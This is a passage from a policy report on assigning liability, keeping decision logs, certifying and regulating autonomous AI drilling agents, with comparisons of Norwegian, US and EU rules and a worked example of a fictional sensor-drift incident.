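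Drilling contracts often use an arrangement called knock-for-knock, in which the operator and the drilling contractor each pay for injuries to their own employees and damage to their own equipment, whoever caused them. The operator usually also pays to regain control of the well. Hnatushenko and colleagues point out that IADC's model contracts are written for a human driller in physical control and have no clauses for autonomous mode. It is also unclear whether a court would treat a drilling agent as a product, whose maker can be liable for a defect without negligence, or as a service, where the injured party has to prove negligence.

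### The responsibility matrix

Hnatushenko and colleagues propose dividing liability among three companies:

| Company | Duties |
|---|---|
| Operator | Set the pressure and rock-strength limits; provide an emergency stop and a fallback plan |
| AI vendor | Use representative training data; test across all the conditions the agent is meant for; make sure small sensor changes don't cause erratic behaviour |
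| Integrator, which connects the agent to the rig | Detect faulty or falsified sensor readings; make every switch between human and AI control clear and recorded |

They add a presumption based on the agent's operational design domain, a written list of the conditions in which it is certified to operate. If the agent causes harm within those conditions, a court would presume the vendor or the integrator is liable. If it causes harm outside them, the court would presume the operator is liable, because the operator should have intervened or left the agent switched off. Either side could rebut the presumption with evidence. Vendors would also have to carry insurance against errors in their algorithms.

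This is a proposal for new law and contracts and is weak evidence about current practice. The paper cites works on healthcare technology for its description of the drilling industry's guidelines. The matrix also leaves out the drilling contractor, which employs the driller, and has no row for the driller or the onshore engineer.

### One incident worked through the matrix

Suppose an agent has authority to change the pump rate within a calculated limit, as in the earlier example where the rock fractures at 485.6 bar. The downhole gauge has drifted over six hours and now reads 466.5 bar, which is 12 bar below the true pressure. The agent raises the rate from 2,000 to 2,330 litres per minute, which is within the limit. The gauge then shows about 475 bar, but the true pressure is about 487 bar and the rock fractures. Mud drains away and a kick follows. The driller sees the return flow fall,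 slows the pumps and closes the well. Nobody is hurt, but the operator loses a section of hole worth $6 million.

| Party | What investigators find |
|---|---|
| Operator | Reserved 10 bar for errors and relied on one gauge |
| AI vendor | Tested the agent with gauge errors of up to 5 bar, and said so in its documents |
| Integrator | Set the gauge-drift alarm at 15 bar to avoid false alarms, so it never sounded |
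| Drilling contractor | Its driller responded promptly and correctly |

The integrator failed most clearly, because detecting sensor drift was its job. The operator shares some of the blame for accepting an alarm threshold larger than its own reserve.

The presumption is less helpful because it depends on which conditions the design domain lists. Hnatushenko and colleagues would define the domain by rock type, pore pressure, temperature and deviation from the planned path. All four were normal, so a court would first presume the vendor or the integrator responsible. But if the vendor had also listed "gauge accurate to within 5 bar", the agent would have been outside its domain, and the court would first presume the operator responsible, even though the operator had no way of knowing that the condition wasn't met. A vendor therefore has a reason to define the domain narrowly. The operator's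 contract should name who monitors each condition and who must switch the agent off when one is no longer met.

Because the matrix isn't law, the operator would probably pay for the lost hole first and then try to recover the money from the integrator, whose contract may cap what it owes. A fair rule would hold employees responsible only for what they could see, had time to act on and had the authority to stop, so the driller should not answer for an error that no display showed. ExxonMobil's reviewers ask who is accountable before they accept an autonomy level, which is better than settling it after an accident.

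### The decision log

Investigators could reconstruct this incident only if the system had kept the right records. Hnatushenko and colleagues want a "drillable black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders. In each control cycle, about every 200 milliseconds, it would record:

- the sensor data the agent used
- the action it chose and up to three that it rejected
- its confidence in each option and its estimate of the risk
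- any human override, and how long after the agent's action it came

The system would hold the latest 60 seconds of data in a buffer and save it permanently only after an anomaly, such as a pressure spike, an override or low confidence. The researchers chose this because they expect storing every cycle of a multi-week operation to take petabytes.

That one-petabyte estimate looks much too high. Five records a second for 30 days is about 13 million records. At a generous 10 kilobytes each, they would fill 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Reaching one petabyte would take about 77 megabytes per record, so the estimate makes sense only if the log includes something like raw high-speed vibration data.

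The 60-second buffer would also have failed in the incident above. The pumps speed up by 100 litres per minute each minute, so the true pressure passed the fracture pressure about two minutes and 40 seconds after the agent's command. By the time falling return flow triggered the recorder, the buffer would no longer have held the command or the six hours of drift. A company should keep a record of every decision and limit check for the whole well, and use a short buffer only for bulky raw signals.

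Logging can also slow the agent down. Hnatushenko and colleagues describe an operator that either breaks the rules by omitting records or reacts too late because it keeps them, but they have not yet measured the delay. For records this small, the controller can probably send its command first and then pass a copy to a separate computer, which writes the log without delaying the next cycle.

The dispute over trade secrets is harder to resolve. Hnatushenko and colleagues would give regulators the log with no exemption for secrecy, arguing that it contains inputs, outputs and scores but not the model itself. Vendors can reasonably reply that 13 million examples of what an agent did in known conditions could help a competitor train an imitation. The researchers themselves propose that auditors use such data to build an approximate copy of the agent's decision rules every six months. As a workable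 compromise, the operator or an independent custodian could keep the full log, and regulators and accident investigators could read it under a duty of confidentiality.

The log should also record details that the proposal omits, including the software version, the permission in force and what the driller's screen displayed. Without a record of the screen, nobody can judge fairly whether the driller should have noticed the problem.

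### Norway: the company has to show that it is safe

Norway's rules mostly state the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method, so they apply to AI agents without mentioning AI. Havtil enforces five sets of these regulations and publishes guidelines that refer to industry standards. Companies usually follow the standards because, as Markussen and colleagues explain in DNV's report for Havtil, they otherwise have to show that their own approach is at least as good. When DNV finished the report in December 2024, no standard covered the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. A company that wants to use an agent therefore has to build most of the safety argument itself, and DNV recommends that the industry write joint guidelines to share the work.

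One principle behind the regulations is that no single component failure or human mistake may lead to unacceptable consequences. The constructed incident shows how an agent can violate this principle, because the agent and the limit meant to restrain it both relied on the same faulty gauge.

Havtil asked DNV to cover data quality, training and retraining, testing, transparency and explainability, and how a system communicates uncertainty to its users. The risks DNV identified include insufficient training, poor data and models that get worse over time. A company should therefore document how it tested the system and how it will requalify it after retraining.

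The report also explains why AI is hard for people to oversee. A person needs both enough time and a deep understanding of the process to catch an AI error. Markussen and colleagues consider that understanding more important in most cases than knowing how the AI works. Even experts may miss small deviations, which is a particular problem where the margins are also small. Bad data can mislead the operator and the software at the same time. DNV therefore wants the industry to explore automatic detection of unsafe conditions caused by AI.

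These questions also apply to agents labelled "advisory". DNV counts advisory, planning and condition-monitoring software as safety-related, because a wrong recommendation can lead to an accident. Requirements are much looser for systems that affect only production, so a company has an incentive to describe an agent as a production tool. An assessor should check what happens to the well if the agent's output is wrong.

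### The United States: named people must watch and act

US offshore rules are more specific about the roles people must fill. The operator must have someone on site who represents its interests. Under the rules described earlier, someone must also watch the rig floor, and only one named person can decide to restart work after an imminent danger. An agent can assist these people but cannot take their place, however well it performs in tests.

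The rules also make the leaseholder, the designated operator and whoever performs the activity jointly responsible for compliance, although US courts have limited how far regulators can enforce this against contractors. It is easy to identify who performs the activity when a driller moves the pipe, but harder when an agent does. The obvious candidate is the contractor whose equipment the agent controls, but the vendor's remote staff might also qualify if they can change the agent's settings during the job.

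An inspector can check the US requirement quickly by looking for the person on the rig floor. But a company could meet it with a driller who is present and doesn't know what the agent is doing. Norway's approach is better at exposing that weakness, provided the regulator has enough expertise to challenge the company's argument. US operators can also ask the regulator to approve an alternative procedure that is at least as safe, so the two approaches are not entirely different.

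### Whether a drilling agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act's current text, it is doubtful that most drilling agents fall within this category, although Hnatushenko and colleagues conclude that autonomous drilling falls "squarely" within it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The first is through the list of uses in Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure. The second applies if the system is a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product.

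The infrastructure entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list oil. An exploration well doesn't supply gas to anyone, and it is uncertain whether drilling a production well counts as supply. The only gas example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is a tool that predicts pipeline maintenance, which the Commission places outside the category because separate safety systems keep working.

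According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines add the condition that the company using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could then be high-risk at one company and not at another.

The agent must also be a safety component, which the European Union redefined in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance or automation does not qualify unless its failure would create such a danger. For example, a program meant only to speed up drilling could fracture the rock if it misjudged the pressure, so a regulator could argue that it is a safety component even if its supplier cited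 the stated purpose.

In the Commission's examples, software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support shutdown decisions is high-risk, but software that warns the control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several, is not. A kick-warning agent resembles both. Splitting a system into several agents wouldn't avoid the question of whether it is high-risk, since the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines also cover linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

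The July regulation changed the machinery route more, moving machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risk in Europe, says a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

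The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That might include a kick detector that uses machine learning and closes the well, though it is debatable whether a model that stops learning before installation counts as self-evolving. The regulation also excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery installed on them, so it would not cover a drillship. The table interprets how both routes would apply to four hypothetical systems, but its answers are not legal rulings.

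| System | Critical-infrastructure list | Machinery law |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling-speed optimiser on an onshore exploration well, with independent pressure limits | No | Probably not a safety component |
| Learned kick detector that closes the well, on a fixed oil platform | No, because oil is not listed | Possibly |
| The same detector on a drillship drilling for oil | No | No, because the unit is mobile |
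| Leak detector that shuts down a gas terminal run by a designated critical entity | Probably | Only if it is part of a machine |

Other product laws in Annex I, such as the one on equipment for explosive atmospheres, need a separate check.

The high-risk duties for listed uses such as critical infrastructure start on 2 December 2027, and those for products on 2 August 2028. An infrastructure system in use before the 2027 date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. This may give a company a reason to install an agent early and then put off improving it. Markussen and colleagues warn that Norwegian companies running gas infrastructure critical to the EU also need to prepare.

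An agent that EU law does not classify as high-risk can still cause a blowout. The classification determines which paperwork the law requires, so the company needs its own risk grading either way.

### Official advice on language models

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most direct official statement about language models in industrial control. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

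The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads operators.

The statement is strong advice, but the guidance is voluntary, and "safety" in it means physical safety, not cybersecurity. The guidance allows language models in other work, which the agencies expect mostly in business systems, possibly using data exported from the control network. On a rig, the advice would rule out a language model that decides whether to close a well or accept a barrier test. A fixed rule can still close the well. A language model could summarise the test readings for the person who decides, but the second reason also applies to the summary, so that person needs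 the original readings.

For AI in general, CISA and its partners recommend limiting active control without a person in the loop. They also recommend keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and logging the AI's actions under its own identity. An investigator could then tell whether the driller or the agent changed the pump rate, which is impossible if the agent uses the driller's login.

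The advice on contracts helps assign responsibility. Owners should require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products, say where the models run, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should also control when to disable those features. In the constructed incident, a reporting requirement could have obliged the vendor to tell the operator about an earlier failure caused by gauge drift on someone else's rig.

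### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its design and working environment. Hnatushenko and colleagues similarly want a certification body for drilling AI, inspired by the aviation software standard DO-178C. This body would examine where the training data came from, how realistic the simulator is, and how the agent handles extreme cases.

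For a drilling agent, the issuer would have to test one exact combination of model, tools, control-system limits and sensors. Besides the earlier tests with unanswered approval requests and false readings, it would have to run the agent outside its design domain to see whether the agent hands over control, simulate enough emergencies to support a claim about rare failures, and watch real crews take over.

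A certificate would spare each operator from repeating all the vendor's tests, which a small operator may not have the staff to do. But the aviation model fits learned systems poorly, for the same reason that functional safety standards do. An update could also make the certificate obsolete within weeks. The biggest limitation is that an issuer can't know the pressure margin in a well nobody has drilled. A certificate could therefore set a maximum autonomy level, but the operator would still have to choose the level for each well.

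The EU's July regulation is a small step towards qualified assessors. It includes agentic AI in the codes that define which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. But those bodies assess products before sale and do not decide what an agent may do on a particular rig.

### Documents an assessor should expect

An assessor may work for the regulator, an insurer or the operator's own safety department. The list below applies to any of them.

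| Document | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Permission table | The agent's level for each decision, the conditions, the signatures and the expiry date |
| Design-domain statement | The tested rock, depths, mud and sensor accuracy, and who monitors each condition |
| Risk grading | Complexity, uncertainty, severity and likelihood for each operation, with separate limits on severe outcomes |
| Test report | Every serious failure, the number of independent runs, and what the simulator leaves out |
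| List of limits | Which ones the equipment enforces and which are only written policy |
| Crew records | Takeover times, planted errors caught, and the maximum number of rigs per supervisor |
| Change record | Every update to the model, tools, memory or behaviour settings, with the tests that followed |
| Decision log | Commands, refusals, overrides and screen contents for the whole well |
| Responsibility schedule | Each company's duties, indemnities, liability caps and insurance |
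| Legal classification | Why the company considers the agent high-risk or not, and which change would reopen the question |

Even complete documents may not match how the system is actually run. To check, the assessor can pick one command from the log, such as an increase in pump rate during the night shift, and ask the company to show who permitted it, which limit applied, which software version issued it and who was watching. If the night crew's answers differ from the documents, the company should withdraw the agent's authority over that decision until it finds out why.
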